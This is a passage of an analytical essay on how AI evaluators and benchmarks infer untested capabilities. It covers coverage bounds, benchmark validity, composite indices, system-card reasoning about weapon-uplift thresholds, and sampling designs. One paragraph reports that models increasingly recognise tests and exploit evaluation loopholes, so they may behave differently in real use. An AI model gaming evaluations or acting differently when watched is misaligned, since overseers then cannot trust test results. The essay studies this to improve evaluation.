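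Most of the jaggedness also disappears in 50 dimensions. Take two tasks, one farther from its nearest known point than 90 percent of tasks and the other farther than only 10 percent. On a line, the first is about 22 times as far from its nearest known point as the second, but in 50 dimensions it is only about 6 percent farther. Real models are clearly jagged, so probably either their knowledge is clustered or tasks differ in fewer than 50 ways that matter. Clustering would make the discrepancy larger than a factor of two if users' tasks were spread evenly, but smaller if those tasks clustered in the same places as the models' knowledge.

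The discrepancy also depends on how quickly errors grow with the length of a gap. In Gans's model, errors grow in proportion to length, and users meet twice the benchmark's average error. If errors grew with the square of the length, users would meet three times the benchmark's average. If errors didn't depend on length, there would be no discrepancy. Nobody seems to have measured how errors grow with gap length in real models.

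Gans also assumes that the AI always makes the best guess its knowledge allows. Such an AI would give the same answer every time, unlike the models Kelly and colleagues tested. Gans's model also implies that very similar tasks have similar expected errors, but the tested models often failed only one version of a question. This isn't decisive evidence against his model, because two questions that look alike to a person may be very different tasks for an AI.

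Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, write that jaggedness "is not yet measured" and propose an index for it. For each task, they calculate how many human standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average. The index is the standard deviation of those results. In their example, which uses only a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles, the index falls from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because the newer model is much better at the puzzles. This fall is consistent with Gans's model, in which the absolute differences in error between tasks also shrink as knowledge grows and only the relative differences stay the same.

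Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the strengths and weaknesses that benchmarks show with those that users perceive. That would come closer to testing Gans's main claim, but users' perceptions can be wrong. A proper test would need a record of how often the AI failed on the tasks users gave it.

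## What do evaluations leave untested, and how is the gap filled?

Nobody can record how often an AI fails at users' tasks until people start using it. Developers and officials have to judge a new model before then, from whatever test results they have. They make the same kind of inference as users do, but with more data and usually more at stake.

How much they have to infer depends partly on *coverage*, the share of the relevant tasks or skills that an evaluation samples. Suppose a test covers a share *c* of the tasks that matter, and the model succeeds at a share *a* of those. Its success rate on all the tasks is lowest if it fails everything untested and highest if it fails none of it:

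$$c\,a \;\le\; \text{overall success rate} \;\le\; c\,a + (1-c)$$

If a model scores 90 percent on a test that covers 40 percent of the relevant tasks, its success rate across all of them could be anywhere from 36 to 96 percent. More questions of the same kinds won't narrow that range. The evaluator has to test other kinds of task or assume something about them.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with larger numbers.

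A test's validity also depends on what its results are used to claim. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a collection of word problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics. Its designers also mention logical reasoning in general, but Bean and colleagues are less sure what the test shows about that.

### Titles that claim more than the questions

Raji, Bender and colleagues made an early version of this criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They argue that benchmarks of "general" ability give a very broad name to a finite and rather arbitrary collection of tasks. The title refers to a Sesame Street storybook in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, but its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

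One of their examples is GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. The final set had two tasks about single sentences, two about similarity and paraphrase, and four about inference. It barely tested negation or pragmatics (how context changes what a sentence means). Nonetheless, in January 2021 Microsoft described its model's success on GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

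ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, had a similar problem. Its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45 percent of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1 percent each from China and India.

The criticism of how designers chose these tasks is convincing. Raji and colleagues' further claim, that no dataset can measure general ability, is harder to accept. An opinion poll can estimate a whole country's views from 1,000 people if the pollster can draw them at random. A test could likewise estimate a model's success on tasks it leaves out, if its designers could list all the tasks and draw from the list at random. A company could do this with last year's customer complaints, but GLUE's designers could not, because nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding language. This is a good reason to follow the paper's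 advice to build benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks.

### What designers report about their benchmarks

To check how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues worked with a team of 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences up to 2024. About 78 percent of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but roughly half of those definitions were contested. In 61 percent, the ability combined several skills, so a single score could hide a weakness in one of them.

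Designers often used questions that were easy to obtain. About 12 percent relied entirely on such questions, and another 27 percent did so in part. Only 17 percent used any random sampling. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-English request into a working database query.

About 53 percent of the papers offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used statistical tests or gave margins of error. Only 31 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting. This may be the most useful figure for inferring untested skills, because without that comparison a reader can't tell how well the score carries over to real work.

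These figures describe what authors did and reported. They don't measure how far the benchmarks mislead people, because a test can be valid even if nobody argues that it is. The percentages are also approximate. Two reviewers classified 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76 percent of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

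### What an intelligence index covers

Many readers see only a single combined score. One of the best-known is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, version 5.0 of the index combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Evaluation | Items | What the model has to do | Weight |
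|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 91 | Complete projects and produce files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 657 | Automate steps in business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 100 | Answer questions about a long document | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Complete tasks at a command line | 10% |
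| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | Complete scientific tasks at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | 40 | Give answers as code, formulas or numbers | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 | Answer questions without inventing facts | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | Answer knowledge and reasoning questions | 10% |

The number of questions on a skill is a poor guide to how much that skill counts toward the score. The two general tests supply 78 percent of the questions but a quarter of the score. One CritPt problem has 50 times the weight of one AA-Omniscience question. Coding and command-line work make up 40 percent of the score, including the larger of the two science tests, which also takes place at a command line.

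Software can check the results of both science tests. The tests can show that a model carries out an analysis correctly, but they are much weaker evidence that it can choose a good research question or notice that a finding is an artefact. Someone who reads "Science: 25%" and expects good scientific judgement is inferring an untested skill.

The index is text-based and mainly in English. Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately. None of the nine evaluations is a conversation with a person. An architect who wants help reading floor plans would do better to check the separate image results, since leading models can differ widely in how well they interpret images.

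Averaging scores also treats a point on one test as comparable to a point on another. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who objects that 80 percent accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but anyone picking wild mushrooms to eat needs at least 99 percent.

Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and item counts and warns that the index may not apply to every use, so a careful reader can work out most of what the index leaves out. But most people who see a ranking of "intelligence" probably won't look up the table.

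### What a system card measures and infers

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The two are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic released their successors in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

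The card covers far more than the index. Its capabilities chapter alone includes software, mathematics, long documents, web search, teams of agents, images, computer use, office work, healthcare, other languages and the life sciences. But its most important conclusions concern abilities that nobody can safely or practically test in full. Anthropic therefore has to combine measurements with *proxy tasks*, which stand in for those abilities, and with broader inferences.

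| Conclusion about the model | Main evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| It does well on two long virology tasks | Scores of 0.81 and 0.87, against a bar of 0.80 | Measured |
| It answers illustrated virology questions better than experts | A score of 0.58, against an expert average of 0.22 | Measured |
| It may be able to help someone with basic training make a known weapon | Virology scores, and greater overall strength than earlier models | Proxy tasks and general capability |
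| It can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Weaknesses that experts found while working with it | Proxy tasks and expert judgement |
| It can't replace Anthropic's own researchers | Staff experience, and a test on past engineering problems | Proxy task and expert judgement |
| The public version is no better at hacking than an older model | Filters that pass flagged requests to the older model | Inferred from the safeguards |

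The last conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. On most interfaces, when the filters flag a request to Fable 5.1 as risky, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The filters consistently fired on Anthropic's hacking evaluations, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and reports no separate results for it. This is reasonable for requests like those in the evaluations. But the same card states that Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, so the newer model's ability may be available for at least one kind of cyber task.

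### Ruling an ability out

Safety evaluators can't ask someone to build a weapon with a model's help, but they can give the model an easier task that building a weapon would require. If the model fails, they can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability.

This argument works only if a model with the dangerous ability would almost certainly pass the easier test. Let *p* be the evaluator's initial estimate that the model has the ability, *s* the chance that a model with the ability would pass, and *f* the chance that a model without it would fail. After a failure, the estimate should be

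$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose an evaluator initially estimates a 20 percent chance that a model has an ability, and half of the models without that ability would fail the test. If 99 percent of models with the ability would pass, a failure lowers the estimate to 0.5 percent, which nearly rules the ability out. If only 70 percent would pass, a failure lowers the estimate only to 13 percent.

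Evaluators can trust a proxy too much when they assume that a model finds the same tasks easy as people do. For example, an evaluator who used nearly solved boards as the easy test for Bhatia's puzzle network would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve a scrambled one.

A model can also fail because the evaluator did not draw out its full ability. The final version of Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse some biology tasks, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Faulty grading can also make a capable model fail. In one test on evading safety checks at gene-synthesis companies, the automatic scoring may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not, and Anthropic plans to drop it.

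Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole can make a model look better than it is. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous ability. Both problems are reasons to expect a model's test results to differ from its real-world performance, even on tasks that were tested.

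Another possibility is that a model improves with practice after its release. Epoch AI points out that tests done before then can't set an upper limit on its ability if so. In Epoch's test, models play a long board game repeatedly, and as of August 2026 they had learned little from one game to the next. But Mythos 5.1 did better at designing and predicting RNA sequences when it could read eight reports on an earlier model's attempts. It also had 24 hours instead of two, so the reports may not explain all of the improvement, but a determined user could provide both the reports and the extra time.

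### When the model passes

Evaluators learn much less from an easier test when the model passes than when it fails. In the example with the 99 percent pass rate, a pass raises the estimate only from 20 to 33 percent, because half of the models without the dangerous ability would pass too. Anthropic calls its RNA task "necessary but insufficient" for this reason. It compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The model beat the 90th percentile at predicting how sequences would perform and the 75th at designing new ones. This removes one reason to think that the model couldn't design a dangerous sequence, but doesn't show that it could.

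As models improve, evaluators run out of easy tests that models fail. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic's recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research, and it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

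Anthropic now relies mainly on weaknesses that specialists noticed while working with Mythos 5.1 to rule out expert-level help with new weapons. The model rarely produced new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes misreported the findings of earlier research. The reasoning is still that a model that lacks a necessary skill can't have the dangerous ability. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that a team couldn't make up for the weakness. Anthropic's threshold concerns a well-resourced team, and the card reports that knowledgeable users caught more of the model's errors.

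One exercise suggested that the model can replace some expertise. Teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered pathogen. Two teams had plant specialists and three had general microbiologists, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Anthropic agrees that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though specialists still noticed details that the model missed. Five teams are too few to confirm this, and the task was defensive.

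Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, writes that decisions of this kind are ultimately "a function of vibes". Mowshowitz agrees that the newer model does not cross the threshold for new weapons, but asks what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. No report in that card's exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a reader can't tell whether a 5 would have changed the decision. This seems a fair criticism, because an evaluator who sets no limit in advance can always conclude that the latest improvement was too small to matter.

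### Assuming an ability

Anthropic makes the opposite inference about help with known weapons. It acknowledges in its September card that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold for such help. But it treats Mythos 5.1 as passing because the model is generally more capable than earlier models, which Anthropic had already treated as passing.

Predicting whether a model has a dangerous skill from its overall capability is justified if the skill rises with overall capability among comparable models and the evaluator knows roughly how much capability the skill requires. A prediction based on overall capability alone, without support for these two conditions, could be capability halo error.

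As a precaution, the inference needs much less support. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate work they block. The safeguards are worthwhile if

$$p\,H > C$$

If the harm prevented by restricting a model would be 100 times the loss from restricting it, a probability of just over 1 percent that the model has the ability is enough to justify the restriction. Anthropic can therefore reasonably restrict a model that it thinks probably lacks the ability.

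Readers may mistake the precaution for a finding. The card's summary says that Anthropic judges the model to have the ability, while the detailed section says only that it may. Another developer could cite the summary as evidence that models of this strength can help build weapons, and the claim would seem to be confirmed with each later model, without anyone having tested the ability directly. Safeguards can also keep a biologist from doing useful research, and Anthropic acknowledges that its cyber filters block some harmless requests.

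Evaluators can also draw reassuring conclusions from general capability. Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch's capability index to look for signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Mythos 5.1 scored about 162, in line with the recent trend, from which Anthropic infers that progress has not accelerated further. The 95 percent interval for that score, 158 to 169, includes the scores of the previous two leading models, 159 and 161. The score also rests on 46 benchmarks, compared with 97 for Mythos 5.

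Even a precise overall index might not show an important change in one skill. METR, an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, tested Mythos 5.1 on a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. The model did markedly better than earlier public Claude models. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some skills relevant to AI research, but also thought that training might have targeted tasks similar to the contest. The model remained below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual reasoning. The index alone would not have shown an evaluator this strength or these weaknesses.

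Anthropic considers the index but gives most weight to its staff's experience of using the model. It looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. By November it was harder to argue that no such doubling had occurred. According to Mowshowitz, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that the newer model did not cross the threshold, because a range that extends to 3 can't rule out a doubling.

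### How well do professionals judge?

The experiments described earlier tested lay people's beliefs, and specialists might make better inferences about untested skills. The September card contains some indirect, mixed evidence on specialists.

Experts can disagree widely about the same model. Three chemistry specialists rated how much Mythos 5.1 would help with a dangerous project, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. The experts developed their own scenarios, and some of the disagreement may have arisen because the model was much better at some scenarios than at others. If so, each expert saw only some of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and a panel of three could easily miss a serious strength.

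Professional users may also overestimate how much a model helps them. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. METR suspects that these estimates were too high. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress at less than a factor of two, but that figure measures something different, since a programmer who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

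An overall impression of a model can influence how experts interpret a test. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 at diagnosing old problems in Anthropic's software, but staff had found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the result may be an artefact, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. This could well be right, but an evaluator influenced by a halo effect would also look for a flaw in the test when a favoured model did badly. If Anthropic is mistaken, the error would do little harm, since a safety assessment should lean towards overestimating ability.

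Outside evaluators also have to infer a great deal. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had access to the model for ten working days and ran only a few tests of its own. These tests showed the same weakness in open-ended work that the employee had described. The agreement is encouraging, but METR already knew the employee's impression, so this was not a blind prediction.

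None of this measures how accurately professional evaluators predict results they have not seen. A direct test would give them a model's scores on some tasks and ask them to predict its scores on others. Researchers could then compare their predictions with those of lay people and of a simple formula fitted to earlier models. The findings that METR shared contain no such predictions, so it is unclear whether professional evaluators are less prone to capability halo error than other people or just have better data.

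### The designers' reply

Nobody has the money to test everything. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes older benchmarks as short, text-only questions that were easy to grade and that human experts answered better than models. Models have largely mastered such tests. A new benchmark can add images, longer tasks or answers that are harder to grade, but each addition takes more time and money. Tests of AI research skills are especially expensive because realistic experiments need a lot of computing power. They are also hard to make realistic because outsiders know little about how the leading companies work.

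Benchmarks can become more informative even as their coverage falls. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker accepts that benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of the questions people have about AI, but argues that they provide more information than before. Suppose that tests once answered 50 of 100 questions worth asking and now answer 200 of 1,000. They answer four times as many questions, although coverage has fallen from 50 to 20 percent.

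Sometimes an extra test isn't worth running. Anthropic may skip expensive studies for a model that is no more advanced than its predecessors, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. This is sensible if the strictest safeguards are already in place, but riskier when a company has weaker safeguards because it believes the model lacks an ability, since one surprising result could then change the decision.

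The best argument for broad indices is that they predict much of what they don't test, because models' scores on different skills tend to rise together. This correlation also weakens the complaint that GLUE's tasks are arbitrary. If most language skills share a general factor, even a haphazard collection of tasks will rank models fairly well.

But researchers can calculate those correlations only for skills that somebody has measured, and designers prefer skills that are cheap to test and easy to grade, so the skills they leave out differ systematically from the ones they test. The experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 most often criticized its originality, strategic judgement and sense of its own uncertainty, which are all hard to grade automatically. If such skills are less strongly correlated with the general factor than coding and mathematics are, an index will predict them less well than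 its record on other benchmarks suggests.

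## Which ways of choosing tests guard against halo error?

Evaluators always have to infer some skills, but their choice of tests determines which claims the results support. A well-chosen test can let them measure how skills go together rather than assume it.

| Design | What an evaluator can claim | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from real use | A failure rate for requests like those on record | Grading work that has no answer key | Nobody has tried some tasks yet |
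| Stratified sampling | A result for each group on a list, and an average over the list | Specialists in every field | Some groups get one or two tasks, and the list has gaps |
| Adaptive testing | A position on one scale, from few questions | Answers from many earlier models | It skips questions that the model should find easy |
| Search for weaknesses | That a particular weakness exists | Computing time and retests | It gives no average |
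| Near-identical variants | That a success did not depend on one version of a question | Little | They add no new kinds of task |
| Transfer checks | How far off predictions about new domains tend to be | Tests in extra domains | Past errors may not apply to a new kind of model |

### Random sampling from real use

A company that already uses a model can pick some of its staff's past requests at random and have specialists grade the results. Every request is equally likely to be picked, so the estimate doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which skills are related.

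Suppose a law firm draws 300 requests and finds no failures. If the model fails a share *q* of all the firm's requests, the chance of finding none in the sample is

$$(1-q)^{300}$$

When *q* is 1 percent, this chance is about 5 percent, so the firm can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The number of requests in the archive hardly matters, but a tighter limit requires testing many more of them. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the firm would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

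The limit applies only to requests that the firm could have drawn. Bhatia's random test boards did not reveal that the puzzle network would fail on nearly solved ones, and the law firm's result would likewise provide no information about work that its lawyers had never given the model. If the good result encourages them to try new kinds of request, and these make up a tenth of next year's total, the model could fail every new one, which would raise the overall failure rate to almost 11 percent. Random sampling protects the firm from halo error about its current tasks, but not about new ones, where people are most exposed to it.

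A model with a low average failure rate can still fail often on a rare kind of request. If 2 percent of the firm's requests concern employment tax, the sample will include about six of them. If the model succeeds on all six, the firm can conclude only that it probably fails fewer than 39 percent of such requests, at the same level of confidence.

Records of use also leave out tasks that people avoid giving the model. Lawyers who think it is bad at finding precedents won't ask it for any, so the sample won't show whether they are right. The records have to come from the setting the claim is about, too. *ShellBench* (2026), for example, bases all its tasks on real user requests, but people made those requests in a personal context, so a high score is better evidence about personal errands than about office work.

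Grading takes the most work, since real requests come without an answer key. Graders who miss failures will make the model look safer than it is. If the firm's graders notice only three in four failures, its upper limit on the failure rate should be 1.3 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Sampling from a list of occupations

A developer with a new model has no records of its use, so they have to start from a list of skills or occupations. *Stratified sampling* means dividing the tasks into groups, or strata, and drawing test items from every group. This ensures that the test includes small groups, which a random sample can miss. For example, a random sample of 300 items has a 22 percent chance of including none from a field that makes up half a percent of all work.

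In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) used the US government's classification of occupations as their list. They grouped occupations with similar software-based work and left out sectors whose core work isn't digital, leaving 55 subfields in 13 larger groups. Specialists submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks, and the researchers turned these into tasks that software can mostly grade. By June 2026 the collection had 1,490 tasks, though 323 still awaited final checks.

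Sun and colleagues also mapped earlier benchmarks onto their list of 55 subfields. MMLU touched 26 of them, GDPval (a benchmark of professional work) touched 16, and Terminal-Bench touched six. Sixteen major benchmarks together missed 13 subfields. *Agents' Last Exam* covers all 55, which is less impressive because its designers drew up the list.

The current version has 122 public tasks. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, reports on its page *Agents' Last Exam* that GPT-6.2 Astra passes 47.5 percent of them, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 46.9 percent and Qwen 4 passes 46.7 percent. These scores span only 0.8 points, the value of one task, so the three models are effectively tied. With only 122 tasks, each model's score could also differ by about 9 points from its score on a much larger set of similar tasks.

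The choice of tasks also affects scores. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent of the 147 tasks in the first public set and 43.4 percent of those in the current one. Someone comparing scores from the two sets could mistake the change of tasks for progress.

Many of the strata contain very few tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 19 public tasks in each of three fields (business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine), but only two in law and one in the social sciences. At the 95 percent confidence level used for the law firm, a model that passed both legal tasks could still fail more than three-quarters of similar ones. If an official reads that the test covers 55 industries and assumes it has checked the model's legal skills, they are making the inference the design was supposed to prevent.

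The overall score also counts every task equally, so business and finance has 19 times the weight of the social sciences. To estimate success across the whole list, an evaluator should weight each group by its share of the work.

Running such a test costs less than building it. A full run of the first public set cost from $21 for GPT-6 Luna to $4,340 for Claude Fable 5. Building the set required more than 250 specialists to supply past projects, specify the correct results and review each other's work.

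### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from a different list, the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. They excluded 21 categories that didn't suit a standard test, such as those that involve physical work or whose results take time to appear. They recruited freelancers to supply past projects from the other 43 categories, and added some work from elsewhere. After several rounds of checks, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation and data analysis.

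Half of the projects had taken a professional at least 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The index is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025, the best AI agent scored 2.5 percent. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

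The index covers 36 percent of Upwork's categories. If every category counted equally, a model that scores 41.3 percent could succeed at anywhere from 15 to 79 percent of the work across all categories.

The excluded work also differs from the work that remains. Mazeika and colleagues dropped projects that required interaction with people, so a high score is little evidence that a model can find out what a client with a vague request wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and two similar benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

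Neither benchmark draws tasks at random within each group. Both rely on projects that specialists were willing to share and that passed quality checks, which may have removed the messiest work. Mazeika and colleagues did find that their projects took about as long as a random sample of Upwork jobs. This suggests that the projects are typical in length, but it doesn't show whether their content is typical.

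### Why every list leaves something out

A test's measured coverage depends on the list of categories used. The freelance index covers 36 percent of Upwork's categories but only 14 of the 55 subfields in *Agents' Last Exam*, or 25 percent. Mazeika and colleagues considered the US government's occupational list and found it a poorer fit for freelance work.

Designers also disagree about what a list of test domains is for. Kan and colleagues think it is a mistake to select domains by their share of the economy or from an occupational classification, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their benchmark covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. *JobBench* (2026) covers 35 occupations, chosen because their workers want more automation and their work has high economic exposure. Either choice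 could suit an investor, but an official deciding whether a model can handle benefit claims would learn little from a benchmark without government work.

A longer list helps, but nobody can list every combination of features that might affect a model. If tasks differed in just 20 yes-or-no ways, such as whether they involve an image or a misleading detail, there would be more than a million combinations. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) mapped 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks onto a list of 1,016 occupations, and even that many tasks could not cover a million combinations.

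People also write the lists, and the distinctions that matter to people may not be the ones that affect a model's results. A skill that is useful in every job, such as knowing when to stop, would rarely have its own entry. Mollick's agents lacked that skill when they wrote their 87,500-word rule book.

### More domains or more questions?

Evaluators with a fixed budget must choose between testing a few domains thoroughly and testing many lightly. *Generalizability theory*, a branch of educational measurement that Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, helps with this choice. The 2026 tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* explains that the theory is used to estimate how well a score would hold up under other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable. Here, those conditions are the domains and items an evaluator could have chosen but didn't.

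A model's average score can be wrong because the evaluator happened to choose domains that suit the model, or because the items within those domains happened to suit it. If the evaluator picks *D* domains at random and divides *N* items equally among them, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N}}$$

σ_d is how much the model's true success rate varies between domains, and σ_i is how much results vary between items within a domain. Suppose σ_d is 0.20, σ_i is 0.45, and the evaluator can run 1,000 items.

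| Design | Standard error of the overall average | Standard error of each domain's own score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 domains, 200 items each | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 50 domains, 20 items each | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 domains, 1 item each | 0.02 | 0.45 |

With five domains, nearly all the error in the overall average comes from the choice of domains, so even 100,000 items would leave a standard error of 0.09. With 50 domains, the average is about three times as precise, but the evaluator learns much less about each domain. A hospital that wants a model only for radiology reports should use its test items on radiology, while an official judging a general-purpose model should spread them across many domains.

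*APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks in only three professions: investment banking, law and management consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a score of 75.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the current version, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. That margin is reasonable for tasks in these three professions. If success varies between professions as much as it varies between domains in the example, using the score to estimate the model's success in professional work generally would require a margin of about 23 points.

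If an evaluator tests every domain of interest, the choice of domains adds no error, and only the items do. *Agents' Last Exam* can therefore support a fairly precise claim about the average over its 55 subfields, but the uncertainty from the choice of domains returns when someone applies the score to work outside those subfields.

More domains usually cost more money, because each one needs its own specialists and software. If adding a domain costs as much as *c* items, the best number of items per domain is

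$$m = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_d}\sqrt{c}$$

With the same spreads, an evaluator should use about 20 items per domain if a new domain costs as much as 80 items, and about seven if it costs as much as ten. Using 200 items per domain would make sense only if a new domain cost as much as about 7,900 items.

### Comparing models and comparing graders

Evaluators need to test fewer domains to choose between two models than to estimate how well either will do, provided both models take the same test. A domain that is hard for every model lowers both scores and leaves the difference unchanged. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar profiles, both doing best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, and worst in education.

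In the example, the variance between domains is 0.04, the square of 0.20. Suppose three-quarters of this variance comes from difficulty that all models share. If two models are tested on the same five domains, the choice of domains adds an error of about 0.06 to the difference between their scores. If each model is tested on a different random set of five, the error is about 0.13.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) considers benchmarks in which one AI model grades the work of others. If the grader favours one system, adding questions only measures that bias more precisely, so evaluators need more graders. Evaluators also need to repeat each question, because a single attempt can't show whether a failure was due to the question or to chance.

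### How much do domains really vary?

The benefit of adding domains depends on how much success varies between them. Researchers have rarely measured this variation well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied generalizability theory to five models' results on safety benchmarks. About 59 percent of the random variance arose because the models' relative results differed between benchmarks. The study's generalizability coefficient was 0.25, which would mean that a quarter of the variation in the models' averages reflected lasting differences between them.

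That would be a strong reason to use more benchmarks, but five models are too few to settle it. The 95 percent interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.88, which is almost the whole possible range. The estimate also changed to 0.58 when the researchers left out a benchmark on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult academic questions, and found that the subject of a question made very little difference. After the researchers removed the general factor, two questions on the same subject were no more closely related than two on different subjects. Spreading a fixed number of such questions over more subjects would therefore do little to improve comparisons between models.

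These were all text-only, multiple-choice questions, about a fifth of the full benchmark, so other kinds of task might vary more. Still, strata help only if they separate tasks that a model does well from tasks that it does badly, and this result suggests that subject labels may not do that. On present evidence, dividing tasks by whether they use images, or by how hard the results are to check, may be more useful than dividing them by subject.

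### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each question based on earlier answers, giving a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this method from human testing to language models.

Adaptive testing saves questions because a result that everyone expected reveals little. In item response theory, the information that a question gives about ability is

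$$k^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model answers correctly and *k* is how steeply that chance rises with ability. If *k* is the same, a question the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly gives about five times as much information about its ability as one it has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly.

Adaptive testing is efficient for ranking models but guards poorly against halo error. An adaptive test that assumes a single ability skips easy questions after a model has answered hard ones correctly, because under that assumption the model is almost certain to get the easy ones right. If such a test of the puzzle network had begun with scrambled boards, it would never have reached the nearly solved ones.

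An evaluator can reduce this risk by running a separate adaptive test in each stratum and adding some easy questions at random. This gives up some of adaptive testing's efficiency, but it can reveal failures that the evaluator would miss by assuming a single ability.

An adaptive test also changes the mix of subjects. On Humanity's Last Exam, engineering items best distinguished between stronger models but made up only 4 percent of the benchmark. An adaptive test would tend to give the leading models many more engineering items, so their results would depend more on engineering than the benchmark's designers intended.

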